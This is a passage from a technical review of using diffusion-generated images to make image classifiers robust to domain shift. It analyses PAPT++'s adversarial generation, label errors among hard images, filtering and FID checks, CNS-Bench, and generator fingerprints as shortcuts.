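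The method first teaches the generator to make good reference images of each class. It draws a batch of $n$ images with the prompt "a photo of a [class]" and adjusts the LoRA weights to minimise

$$L_{\text{ref}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n} S(x_b) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_{\text{div}}}{n(n-1)}\sum_{b\neq b'} h_b^{\top}h_{b'}.$$

$S$ is the score from HPSv2, a network trained on human preferences to rate how well a picture matches its prompt. The vectors $h_b$ are image features from another pretrained network, DINOv2, so the second term is the average similarity between images of the same class. Its weight $\lambda_{\text{div}}$ is 0.02. With this term, pictures of eyeglasses varied in viewpoint, shape and lens colour, whereas without it they tended to show similar frames from the front against a blurred background.

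After 80 optimisation steps, PAPT++ merges the LoRA weights into the model and draws 32 reference images per class. These stay fixed from then on.

### Eight rounds against the classifier

The adversarial stage adds new LoRA weights, $\omega$, and alternates between the generator and the classifier:

1. Train the classifier on the source domain.
2. Freeze the classifier and adjust $\omega$ for ten steps, using the objective below.
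3. Draw 16 new images per class, each labelled with the class in its prompt.
4. Train the classifier for 20 passes on the source images and the generated ones, giving the average loss on each set equal weight.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated classifier and the latest $\omega$, for eight rounds in all.

In step 2, the generator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\omega(z_t^{a},t,k)\big\|^2\Big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\theta;(G_\omega(k),\,k)\big)\Big].$$

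The first term measures the generator's error in predicting the noise $\epsilon$ that was added to a compressed reference image of class $k$ to give $z_t^a$. The second term rewards a high classifier loss on new images $G_\omega(k)$. The denoising error serves as the penalty $R$ in the general worst-case objective, though it is computed only on reference images. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.002.

Eight rounds produce 896 images for the seven PACS classes. The published algorithm trains the classifier on only the latest round's images, but the description of the experiments includes keeping images from earlier rounds too. On VLCS, accuracy was higher after the last round than after the first for all four domains, by up to 4.1 points. If the images accumulated, some of that improvement may come from training on more images.

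To find out how $\omega$ affects the loss, the gradient has to pass back through the denoising steps, as in Yeo and colleagues' prompt search. PAPT avoided most of this work by jumping from a slightly noisy image to a finished one in a single step. PAPT++ begins with the last denoising step and includes one more after every 16 optimisation steps. If step $t$ computes $z_{t-1}=F_t(z_t,\omega)$ and $s$ optimisation steps have already taken place, the gradient is approximately

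$$\frac{d\ell}{d\omega} \approx \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_0}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial \omega},\qquad m = 1+\lfloor s/16\rfloor.$$

The value of $m$ rises from one to five over 80 optimisation steps, whereas generating an image takes 50 denoising steps. The adversary therefore gets no direct signal from the early denoising steps, which largely determine an image's layout, although the weights it changes are used in every step. Xu and colleagues found that the gradual schedule gave reference images with better prompt match and visual quality than the single jump, but they did not compare classifier accuracy.

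### Averages that depend on one source domain

In the table below, each method trains on one domain at a time, or on clean photographs for CIFAR-10-C. "Best other method" refers to the highest score in Xu and colleagues' comparison among methods other than PAPT and PAPT++.

| Benchmark and network | ERM | Best other method | PAPT | PAPT++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 49.3 | 71.9 | 72.7 | 73.4 |
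| VLCS, ResNet-18 | 59.6 | 67.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Office-Home, ResNet-50 | 54.5 | 60.3 | 62.0 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 82.3 |

PAPT++ has the highest average on all four benchmarks, but on PACS the lead over methods with no image generator comes almost entirely from one source domain. A useful comparison is UDIM, which Shin, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Unknown Domain Inconsistency Minimization for Domain Generalization*, designed as an extension of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM looks for classifier weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. UDIM also changes the images, moving each one a fixed distance $\rho_x$ in the direction

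$$g = \nabla_x\Big(\ell\big(\theta;(x,y)\big)+\rho'\,\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(\theta;(x,y)\big)\big\|_2\Big).$$

The altered image has a higher loss, which is also more sensitive to the classifier's weights. UDIM then trains the classifier to reduce that sensitivity and to respond similarly to original and altered images. UDIM is therefore adversarial too, but like ADA it changes pixels directly.

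| PACS source domain | UDIM, ResNet-18 | PAPT++, ResNet-18 | ERM, ResNet-50 | UDIM, ResNet-50 | PAPT++, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 80.5 | 70.0 | 79.9 | 82.4 | 79.2 |
| Cartoons | 80.3 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 84.2 | 82.1 |
| Photographs | 60.9 | 61.1 | 48.1 | 68.8 | 74.5 |
| Sketches | 65.6 | 82.2 | 59.6 | 64.0 | 81.7 |
| Average | 71.8 | 73.4 | 66.9 | 74.9 | 79.4 |

With a ResNet-18 trained on art paintings, PAPT++ scores more than ten points below UDIM. With a ResNet-50, it falls slightly below ERM. When sketches are excluded as a source, UDIM leads PAPT++ by 3.4 points on ResNet-18, and the two methods are level on ResNet-50. Sketches are also the source for which plain text-to-image pictures produced most of PAPT's improvement.

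The UDIM scores may be slightly inflated because Shin and colleagues tried several values for two of its settings and reported the best results. They used a ResNet-50 on PACS, so the ResNet-18 figures come from the PAPT++ comparison.

Results on the other benchmarks are similarly uneven. On Office-Home, PAPT++ beats UDIM by 15 points when the source is clip art but trails it by 0.6 points when the source is ordinary photographs. On VLCS, training on the Pascal VOC photographs gives 73.1% with PAPT++ and 76.7% with ERM. That ERM score comes from outside the PAPT++ experiments, but Xu and colleagues' own classifier scored 71.8% without generated images. A text-to-image model seems to help most when the source domain lacks common kinds of images, such as photographs.

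The gain on CIFAR-10-C is large but hard to interpret. PAPT++ leads ERM by about 14 to 15 points at the four milder levels of corruption and by only 9.6 at the most severe. The extra training images may have raised the classifier's accuracy in general, even on nearly clean pictures. The ERM baseline is also weak, with only 75.9% accuracy at the mildest level. In Calian and colleagues' tests, AugMix alone reached 87.7% accuracy on corrupted images. Their network and training differed, but the comparison gives little reason to use a diffusion model for this kind of shift.

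### How much the classifier's loss adds

PAPT++ differs from PAPT in its use of the classifier, but also in its reference images, sampler, gradient schedule and slightly newer version of Stable Diffusion. The 0.7-point improvement on PACS therefore can't be attributed to adversarial search alone. A better test sets $\lambda$ to zero, which removes the classifier's loss but keeps the references, the eight rounds and the sampler.

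| Version of PAPT++ | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|
| Source domain only | 46.6 | 62.0 |
| Reference images, no adversarial stage | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| No variety term for the references | 68.2 | 72.0 |
| No reference stage | 70.7 | 71.6 |
| No denoising term | 70.7 | 71.7 |
| No classifier loss ($\lambda=0$) | 72.7 | 72.3 |
| Full method | 73.4 | 74.2 |

Removing the whole adversarial stage lowers the PACS score by 5.9 points, but running the stage without the classifier's loss recovers 5.2 of them. The search itself adds 0.8 points on PACS and 2.0 on VLCS. Without the search, the method keeps about 97% of its gain over using the source domain alone on PACS, and about 84% on VLCS. The variety term matters much more on PACS. Choosing references only for matching the prompt gave a worse result than skipping the reference stage.

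Using the classifier's loss raised accuracy for four of the eight source domains in the two benchmarks and lowered it for the other four. The VLCS gain comes from Caltech, where accuracy rose from 62.7% to 71.4%. Across the other three VLCS domains, accuracy fell by 0.3 points on average. Caltech pictures centre on a single object, so a classifier trained on them may have obvious weaknesses that the search can find. On PACS, the loss raised accuracy by 3.7 points when the source domain was sketches and lowered it by 1.7 points when it was art paintings.

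Without the classifier's loss, PAPT++ matches PAPT on PACS and is 1.1 points behind it on VLCS. Its redesigned references and sampler alone did not improve on PAPT, so the classifier's feedback seems to account for the small gains on these two datasets. There is no such ablation for the much larger gains over PAPT on Office-Home and CIFAR-10-C, so it is unclear whether the search is responsible for them.

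Xu and colleagues also measured how hard the generated images were. Feedback raised the loss of the ResNet-18 trained on the source domain only from 0.78 to 0.79, but raised that of a separate ResNet-50 from 6.05 to 6.70. Later rounds target updated versions of the ResNet-18, which could explain why the original's loss barely changed. Both ResNet-50 figures are strange, since giving all seven classes equal probability would produce a loss of only 1.95. The ResNet-50 was confidently misclassifying many images before any search took place.

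A much higher weight on the classifier's loss, $\lambda=0.5$, raised the PACS average to 75.3%, above the published headline result. On VLCS it gave 71.3%, lower than with no feedback. A designer without target images would have little basis for choosing between this weight and the usual one. The sampler's guidance setting controls how closely each denoising step follows the prompt. At the higher weight, the best setting of CFG++, a newer form of guidance, beat the best setting of ordinary guidance on PACS by 2.9 points, more than the search adds at the usual weight.

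### What the semantic constraint permits

The denoising term is supposed to stop the generator from raising the loss by drawing the wrong thing. Xu and colleagues support it with a theorem about the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference images to the generated ones. For class $k$, let $P_A$ be the distribution of the references, slightly blurred so that the divergence is well defined, and $P_\omega$ the distribution of generated images, both in compressed form. Then

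$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_A\,\|\,P_\omega) = \int p_A(z)\,\ln\frac{p_A(z)}{p_\omega(z)}\,dz \;\le\; \gamma_k\,L_{\text{den}}^k + C_k,$$

where $L_{\text{den}}^k$ is the denoising error for that class and $\gamma_k$ and $C_k$ do not depend on $\omega$. A lower denoising error therefore gives a lower ceiling on the divergence.

The trouble lies in the direction of the divergence. The integral averages over the reference images, so a generated image unlike any reference counts only through the probability it takes away from the others. Suppose that a share $\eta$ of the generator's output consists of wrong images, with distribution $Q$, and that the rest matches the references perfectly:

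$$P_\omega = (1-\eta)\,P_A + \eta\,Q.$$

At every point, $p_\omega$ is at least $(1-\eta)\,p_A$, so the ratio inside the logarithm is at most $1/(1-\eta)$. It follows that

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_A\,\|\,P_\omega) \le -\ln(1-\eta).$$

With $\eta=0.2$, the divergence is at most $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ nats. This bound is the same whether $Q$ consists of elephants labelled "giraffe", blank squares or noise.

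Leaving something out costs much more. Suppose that the generator makes no wrong images but gives a fifth of the references only a thousandth of their proper probability. The divergence is then

$$0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9998} + 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.0002} \approx 1.20 \text{ nats},$$

more than five times as high. If the generator never drew those images at all, it would be infinite. So the theorem strongly discourages a generator from forgetting one kind of dog, and only weakly discourages it from adding things that are not dogs. Label preservation needs the opposite emphasis. The reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(P_\omega\,\|\,P_A)$, would provide it, because it averages over the generated images and becomes very large when they fall where the references have almost no probability.

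An adversary can raise the classifier's loss by exploiting this. If correct images have an average loss of 0.5 and wrong ones have a loss of 6, replacing a fifth of the output with wrong images raises the average to 1.6. The ambiguity set can therefore include mislabelled images, and the worst-case term in the coverage-gap bound has to account for them. The constants $\gamma_k$ and $C_k$ have no published values, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how close any actual generator is to its references.

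The denoising term does help. Xu and colleagues had CLIP classify the generated PACS images, and its answers matched the labels for 93.1% of images without the classifier's loss, 87.5% with the full method and 61.8% with the classifier's loss but no denoising term. CLIP can misjudge an unusual picture that is correctly labelled, so the mismatches are not all label errors. But even if the full method had mislabelled all 12.5% of the images that didn't match, these errors could add as little as 0.13 nats to the divergence. The theorem does not explain why the constraint works as well as it does, and PAPT++ does not check individual images for wrong labels.

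### Aiming for uncertainty or usefulness

Other recent methods steer a diffusion model with a classifier without trying to maximise its loss. The steering in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* happens during sampling and leaves the generator's weights alone. At each denoising step, the method makes a quick estimate $\hat x_0$ of the finished picture, computes the entropy $H$ of the classifier's prediction for it, and moves the noisy image $x_t$ towards higher entropy. In simplified form, with $s$ for the usual denoising direction and $w$ for the strength of the steering,

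$$\tilde s(x_t) = s(x_t) + w\,\nabla_{x_t} H\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid\hat x_0)\big).$$

Like the uniform loss in Yeo and colleagues' prompt search, an entropy objective rewards the generator less for drawing a clear elephant labelled "giraffe", but also less for producing images that the classifier confidently gets wrong.

In a test on 100 ImageNet classes, the classifier started with 130,000 generated images and received another 130,000 each time its accuracy stopped improving, for up to two rounds. Training loss rose with each addition, while validation accuracy kept improving. A classifier can therefore learn from images chosen this way, though each round also enlarged the training set.

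*Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune a diffusion model to generate images that are useful for training a classifier. It estimates each image's influence, which is how much training on that image would change the classifier's loss on a validation image. The reward is higher when an image's influence differs more between validation images from different classes. Images with higher rewards tended to lie closer to the classifier's decision boundary, so the method still finds hard examples.

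This reward deals more directly with wrong labels. An elephant mislabelled as a giraffe is hard to classify, but training on it should make the classifier worse on real giraffes, which a measure of influence can detect. The evidence so far is modest. On a set of breast scans, the average gap had a correlation of −0.24 with validation loss, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in loss. The approach also needs labelled validation images, and if those come from the source domain, they may not show which images would help on another domain.

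### Computing cost

PAPT++ needs 17.7 GB of graphics memory at its peak when processing one image at a time, compared with 10.5 GB for PAPT. The longer gradient path probably explains much of the increase. Both would fit on a single high-end consumer graphics card, and PAPT's experiments ran on one. Because it uses LoRA, PAPT++ trains only 23.9 million weights, nearly all of which appear to belong to the ResNet-50 classifier. FDS, another diffusion method that uses classifier feedback, trains 883.5 million.

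Besides using memory, the method adds training time, which Xu and colleagues do not report. The two stages take 160 optimisation steps with a batch size of 64. If each step draws a new batch, the generator makes about 10,000 images during fine-tuning on PACS, in addition to the 224 references and the 896 images for the classifier. The classifier also goes through eight more training stages. The finished classifier runs without the generator, so none of this slows it down.

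Diffusion methods that use less memory can come close to PAPT++. DomainFusion, a 2024 method with a peak memory use of 5.5 GB, averaged 72.40% accuracy when trained on three Office-Home domains and tested on the fourth, while PAPT++ averaged 72.36%. On VLCS, PAPT++ was ahead, with 81.5% against 79.2%.

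## Checking that a synthetic shift is meaningful

A generated image may be hard to classify because it shows a cow on a beach or because it no longer shows a cow, and the classifier's loss is high in both cases. PAPT++'s reference images discourage the second case but don't rule it out.

A correct label isn't enough either. A picture can show its class and still be useless, because it repeats the training set or because the classifier will never meet anything like it. That leaves four separate questions:

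| Question | Measurement | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image still show its class? | Human labels; CLIP and DINO filters | Small details that separate similar classes; a second object |
| Could the change occur? | Judgements by people or by a model that reads images and text | Rare conditions that do occur |
| Is it new relative to the training set? | Distance to the nearest training image | Whether the difference is useful, since pure noise is also far away |
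| Does it resemble the conditions of use? | FID and nearest neighbours among real shifted images | Wrong labels |

A purple cow on a sofa would pass the first and third checks and fail the other two.

### Why hard images have more wrong labels

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images, and 50 of them no longer show the class they are labeled with. The classifier's prediction differs from the label on 45 of those 50 and on 95 of the other 950. If a designer trains on these 140 hard images, 45 of them have false labels. Selecting the hard images has raised the share of false labels from 5% to 32%, with no change to the generator.

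If a share $r$ of the images has lost its class, and the classifier errs on a share $a$ of those and a share $b$ of the good ones, then

$$P(\text{wrong label}\mid\text{error}) = \frac{ra}{ra+(1-r)b}.$$

The problem gets worse as the classifier improves. If $b$ falls from 10% to 2% and nothing else changes, 70% of the hard images have wrong labels. Later rounds of adversarial training therefore need stricter checks than the first. Maximising the loss can also raise $r$, as happened with the elephants and mismatched depth maps in Yeo and colleagues' prompt search.

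Human labels from a recent benchmark show the same concentration. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) generated about 17,800 images with increasing amounts of snow or cartoon style. They set aside the easy ones, which pretrained classifiers recognised and CLIP matched to the class name. People checked the remaining 2,700 or so and judged that about 1,600 did not clearly show their class. That is 59% of the hard images, and 9% of all the images if the easy ones were all correct.

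### What human labels can settle

For CNS-Bench, two people viewed each hard image alongside its class name and chose between "class", "partly class" and "not class". Either person could reject the image by choosing "not class". Giving the name helps people judge unfamiliar classes, such as Weimaraners, but it may also lead them to see the class in an ambiguous image.

*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) avoids that prompting. Three annotators looked at each of 5,400 adversarial images and picked the main subject from four options in random order: the true category, the attack's target category, and two others. They chose the true category more than 99.7% of the time. However, they could not answer "none of these", so they might have chosen "dog" for a badly distorted dog because it still looked more like a dog than like the other options.

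Checking a sample this way is cheap. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of adversarial images, collected 50 annotations for each of three diffusion-based attacks and paid £9 an hour for sessions of about 18 minutes. The sample has to come from the images the search selected, as it did in Poursaeed and colleagues' StyleGAN experiment. In the example above, a random sample of all 1,000 images would suggest an error rate of 5%, but the rate among the hard images is 32%.

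Ordinary annotators may also miss errors that matter. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of an Airbus A320 were recognisable as aeroplanes but often had the engines or wheels arranged wrongly. An ambiguous class name, such as "crane", can also lead the generator to produce the wrong object. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) reduces this problem by giving the generator a real training image as well as the name.

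### Filters that don't discard the useful images

The usual automatic filter uses CLIP to score how well each image matches a phrase such as "a picture of a dog", and rejects images that score low. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* keeps only the top-scoring 30% of each class. This filtering is reasonable for ordinary training data, but an adversarial search looks for unusual images, which are likely to score lowest.

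Dünkel and colleagues filter images using four scores. Two compare the image with text, one using the class name alone and one adding the shift ("in heavy snow"). The other two compare the image with its unshifted version, using CLIP and DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions. They reject an image if it fails on at least two scores. Neither CLIP nor DINOv2 was trained on ImageNet's class labels, which may make them less likely to share the mistakes of the ImageNet classifiers under test.

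The first three rows below give the filters' performance against human labels. The last two apply those rates to the 1,000 images in the example.

| | CLIP text filter | Four-score filter |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-class images rejected | 90% | 88% |
| Good images rejected | 36% | 12% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 88% |
| Out-of-class images left, of 50 | 5 | 6 |
| Good images left, of 950 | 608 | 836 |

Both filters would leave a set with under 1% wrong labels, but the CLIP filter would discard three times as many good images. The good images it discards tend to be the hard ones. When Dünkel and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, its accuracy fell less on the CLIP-filtered images than on the human-checked ones, so the filter made the classifier look more robust than it was. The four-score filter gave an accuracy curve much closer to the one for human-checked images.

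A filter based on a classifier like the one in training is worse still. If the filter is the classifier itself, it rejects all 140 hard images. Suppose instead that it is a different network trained on the same photographs, and that it misclassifies 43 of the 45 bad images and 80 of the 95 good ones. Only two of the 17 hard images that remain are mislabelled, but the filter has discarded 84% of the good ones. If both networks rely on grass to recognise cows, both will fail on a cow on sand, and the filter will discard an image that could have taught the classifier not to rely on grass.

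### Comparing whole sets of images

Filters judge one image at a time. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets, using the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of their features in a pretrained network:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

FID ignores labels, so swapping the labels "cow" and "horse" throughout would not change it. A low FID between the generated and training images means that the generator has produced little of the shift the designer wants. To find out whether generated images resemble the conditions of use, the designer needs real images from those conditions for comparison.

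FID combines two properties that density and coverage measure separately. Density reflects how many generated images lie close to real ones, and coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby. A generator that draws the same realistic cow over and over has high density and low coverage. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* compared 13 text-to-image models from 2022 to 2025 by training classifiers only on their images and testing them on real photographs. Classifiers trained on images from newer models tended to be less accurate, even though those models follow prompts better. When the prompts were bare class names, higher CLIP scores were associated with lower accuracy. The newer models produced a narrow range of attractive pictures, with fine textures that were less realistic than the overall shapes.

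A small distance between generated and real images doesn't guarantee that a classifier that does well on one set will do well on the other. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove that if the two sets don't overlap, a flexible enough two-class classifier can be almost perfect on the generated images and almost always wrong on the real ones, however small the Wasserstein distance between them. They then built such a classifier using 32,200 generated counterparts of ImageNet photographs, and it had an error rate of at most 0.5% on the generated images and 99.25% on the real ones. Ordinary training doesn't normally produce such a classifier. Across many standard networks, errors on generated and real images rose and fell together. But tests on generated images alone can't rule it out.

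### CNS-Bench's graded shifts

CNS-Bench applies several of these checks to one set of images. Its purpose is to test classifiers, and its generator makes no use of their loss. Dünkel and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, learn a prompt embedding that makes Stable Diffusion's pictures resemble ImageNet's.
2. For each class and each of 14 shifts, such as heavy fog or pencil sketch, train a LoRA that captures the difference between the class and the class under that shift.
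3. Add the LoRA weights to the model's own with a multiplier $s$, so that $\theta_s=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$, and raise $s$ from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. Leave the LoRA off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, which keeps the layout similar.
4. Filter the results.

The first step lowered the FID to ImageNet from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on unshifted images from 68% to 74%. Without this step, more of the errors would have come from Stable Diffusion's own style rather than the snow. The third step made 420,000 images, of which 192,168 passed the filter.

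The table shows what happens as the shift gets stronger. The second column comes from the human labels for snow and cartoons before filtering, and the other two come from the finished benchmark.

| Multiplier $s$ | Still clearly in class, before filtering | Shift clearly visible to people | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98% | 24% | 89% |
| 1.5 | 92% | 49% | 85% |
| 2.0 | 84% | 76% | 80% |
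| 2.5 | 71% | 84% | 72% |

People usually could not identify the shift at the mildest of these settings. They usually could at the strongest, but 29% of the unfiltered images at that setting no longer clearly showed their class. After filtering, people judged 3 of 300 random images (1%) to be out of class. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%.

Grading the shift also shows how severe it must be before each classifier first fails on a given picture. Across more than 40 classifiers, failures accumulated gradually with snow but jumped at about $s=1.5$ with cartoons. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the jump may occur because ImageNet has a "comic book" class. If so, some of the failures come from ambiguous labels, since "comic book" is a fair description of a cartoon dog. Rankings also changed with severity. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer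 did better than the other networks at low severity but worse at high severity.

To test whether the generated weather resembles real weather, Dünkel and colleagues used OOD-CV, a set of real photographs with labelled shifts. They trained a ResNet-50 on its ordinary photographs and tested it on generated and real weather images. Accuracy on the generated images stayed near 95% up to $s=1.5$ and then fell, most in fog. It remained higher than accuracy on the real photographs, which was 70.3% for snow, 66.2% for rain and 62.5% for fog (based on only 24 photographs). Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality and partly hidden objects. That is plausible, but it also means that the generated snow reproduces only part of what makes real snowy photographs difficult.

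They also took two real OOD-CV photographs and found the five generated images closest to each in CLIP's feature space. The matches look convincing, but two examples don't show how much of the real set the generator covers. A fuller test would be to find the nearest generated image for every real photograph and examine the worst matches. Images may also be close in CLIP's feature space mainly because they show the same kind of object, even if the weather differs.

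Finally, Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal parts ImageNet and CNS-Bench images. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of real artistic renditions, rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 80.2% to 78.1%. This is good evidence that the styles are realistic enough to be useful. However, ImageNet-R inspired eight of the 14 shifts, so the designers already knew what kind of images to imitate.

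### How far the new images are from the old ones

It is easier to study novelty when a single generator makes both the training set and the test set. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, did this with a diffusion model that turns each latent code into one fixed image. They took training images from one region of codes, $\mathcal{S}_{\text{train}}$, and test images from another, $\mathcal{S}_{\text{shift}}$. The intensity of the shift is the share of the test region that lies outside the training region:

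$$\mathcal{I} = 1-\frac{|\mathcal{S}_{\text{train}}\cap\mathcal{S}_{\text{shift}}|}{|\mathcal{S}_{\text{shift}}|}$$

In one version, the regions are hemispheres of the same sphere. If one is rotated 45 degrees from the other, they share three quarters of their area and $\mathcal{I}$ is 0.25.

The formula uses only area, not where the codes fall. For CIFAR-10 the sphere has 3,072 dimensions, in which random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the published recipe puts its codes in a thin ring on each half. This geometry implies that an angle of 10 degrees is enough to leave the two sets with almost no codes in common. $\mathcal{I}$ can therefore greatly understate how different the sets are.

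Friedman and Chowers also use a measure that works without knowing the regions, the average distance from each of the $M$ test images to the nearest training image:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{shift}}}\;\min_{x'\in D_{\text{train}}} d(x,x')$$

Accuracy fell roughly linearly as this distance grew, even though people saw little difference between the training and test images. Training with random edits made every network more robust but still left a drop of around 10%. Doubling the number of training images from the same region barely changed robustness, but drawing them from the whole space of codes eliminated the drop.

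This means that generating more images like those the classifier already has won't help against a shift. But the training set drawn from the whole space included the test conditions, so the coverage gap was zero. Distance also doesn't measure image quality. At the strongest setting of one shift, the ImageNet pictures had such obvious flaws that Friedman and Chowers usually left them out.

### Does the change have to be plausible?

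ALIA's designers asked only for backgrounds where the object could really appear. *Does Feasibility Matter?* (Liu, Bader and Kim, 2025) tested whether that restriction is necessary by editing photographs of pet breeds, aircraft models and car models, changing only the background, colour or texture. A Yorkshire terrier might appear on a lake shore, which is plausible, or on an oil rig, which isn't.

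GPT-4 proposed the changes, and the researchers removed those that were in the wrong category, which left only 22 of 50 supposedly plausible backgrounds for aircraft. An image generator then made the edits, and a model that reads images and text answered questions such as whether the object could exist in that setting. Each real photograph produced five plausible and five implausible versions. Liu and colleagues used these versions to fine-tune a CLIP classifier and tested it on each dataset's ordinary test photographs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Training on the real photographs alone gave 90.8%.

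| What changed | Edited images only, plausible | Edited images only, implausible | With real photographs, plausible | With real photographs, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 92.0 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Colour | 89.0 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 90.5 |
| Texture | 88.8 | 87.6 | 90.7 | 90.6 |

The plausibility of edits made little difference once the training set included real photographs. Without real photographs, the largest gap was for car textures, where training on plausible edits gave 90.9% accuracy and training on implausible ones gave 87.7%. The type of edit mattered more than its plausibility. New backgrounds raised accuracy whether or not they were plausible, while new colours and textures did not help on average. A pet's coat helps identify its breed, so changing it can remove evidence for the label, which is a failure of label preservation more than of plausibility.

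Filtering the edited images by similarity to their originals would have first removed the helpful edits, which were those with new backgrounds. On a DINO scale where 1 means identical, images with new backgrounds scored 0.83 to 0.86 against their originals, and those with new colours or textures scored 0.93 to 0.96. FID showed the same pattern on aircraft.

Some of the "implausible" images may not have been implausible. Six people checked a sample and disagreed with the intended category for 16% of the implausible edits and 8% of the plausible ones, which would make any real difference between the two groups harder to detect. Liu and colleagues also defined plausibility strictly, counting a car colour as implausible if the manufacturer never offered it, although owners do repaint cars.

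The bigger limitation is that the test photographs came from the same datasets as the training photographs, so the main experiment measured ordinary accuracy. Waterbirds is the exception. Training on real photographs alone gave 85.7% there, adding images with plausible backgrounds raised this to 92.9%, and adding images with implausible ones raised it to 94.5%. The gap was wider when training used only edited images, with 86.6% for plausible backgrounds and 92.4% for implausible ones. This is probably because a plausible background for a waterbird is usually water, which repeats the correlation that the classifier needs to unlearn. Implausible backgrounds may therefore be the most useful when the shift breaks a correlation in the training data.

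### Generator fingerprints

The classifier that Odunlami and colleagues built can be right on generated images and wrong on real ones only if it can tell them apart. Generators leave traces that make this possible. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) describes a generator that trained on JPEG files and reproduced the faint 8 by 8 grid that JPEG compression leaves. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that even passing a real photograph through a VAE and back leaves traces of the decoder. Stable Diffusion uses a VAE to compress its images, so a picture can carry such traces even where the prompt changed nothing.

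These traces are harmless if they occur equally often in every class. They become a shortcut when a designer uses generated images to fill gaps in the training set. Suppose 95 of 100 real birds on water are waterbirds, and the designer adds 90 generated landbirds on water to balance the classes. Water no longer predicts the label, but a classifier can learn that water with traces means "landbird" and water without traces means "waterbird". That rule labels 185 of the 190 pictures correctly without using the bird. Real photographs don't contain the traces, so the rule labels every real bird on water a waterbird, just as the original shortcut did.

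Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove in *From Fake to Real* that adding generated images cannot completely remove this kind of bias, because the additions don't change the proportions among the real photographs. An adversarial generator may make the bias worse, because it concentrates on the pairings that the classifier gets wrong, which are the ones that are rare in the real data.

Their remedy is to train the classifier first on a balanced set of generated images and then on the real photographs, never on both together. They tested it on images of birds and dogs in which the background predicts the class during training. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst combination of class and background.

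| Training | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 30.6 | – |
| Real photographs plus a balanced generated set | 48.9 | 80.7 |
| Real photographs plus generated images that fill the gaps | 59.5 | 68.7 |
| Balanced generated set first, then real photographs | 72.6 | 89.2 |

When the two sources were mixed in training, much of the benefit was limited to the generated images. Separating them helped, but separation can't be the whole explanation, because training on the real photographs first and the generated images second also separates them, and it scored only 59.6% on real images.

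*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) gives a more direct demonstration. It describes a classifier that learned new classes in stages. By the last stage, the classifier had real photographs of only the newest classes and generated images of all the older ones. It then assigned real photographs of older classes to the newest classes, because it had learned to associate real images with those classes.

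A designer can measure the effect of the traces by adding them to real photographs. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* does this using SDEdit with noise of strength $\gamma$, which keeps most of a photograph's content but adds the generator's traces. When the task was to tell aircraft models apart, any amount of noise lowered accuracy. For ImageNet's broader classes, accuracy changed little until $\gamma$ reached 0.5. Even at that strength, the altered photographs were better training data than images generated from text, so traces explain only part of the weakness of generated images.

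The same procedure could serve as a control for an adversarial generator. If every training image passes through the generator, with the search switched on for only some of them, the presence of traces no longer predicts the class. A gain that disappears under this control probably came from the traces. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) applies similar logic to a suspected colour bias, using the same pipeline to generate objects in unnatural colours. The bias vanished even though any traces were still there, so the traces could not have caused it.

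If the generator changes only part of each image, its operator knows which pixels are synthetic. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) uses this information during training to make the classifier rely on the object rather than the synthetic regions around it.

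## Do the gains carry over to real shifts?

Training on a generated image may not improve a classifier's accuracy on photographs from a new hospital or forest, even if the image keeps its label, looks plausible and differs from everything in the training set. Only a test on real shifted images can show whether the training helps, and in many such tests a gain could have other explanations.

### What a convincing test needs

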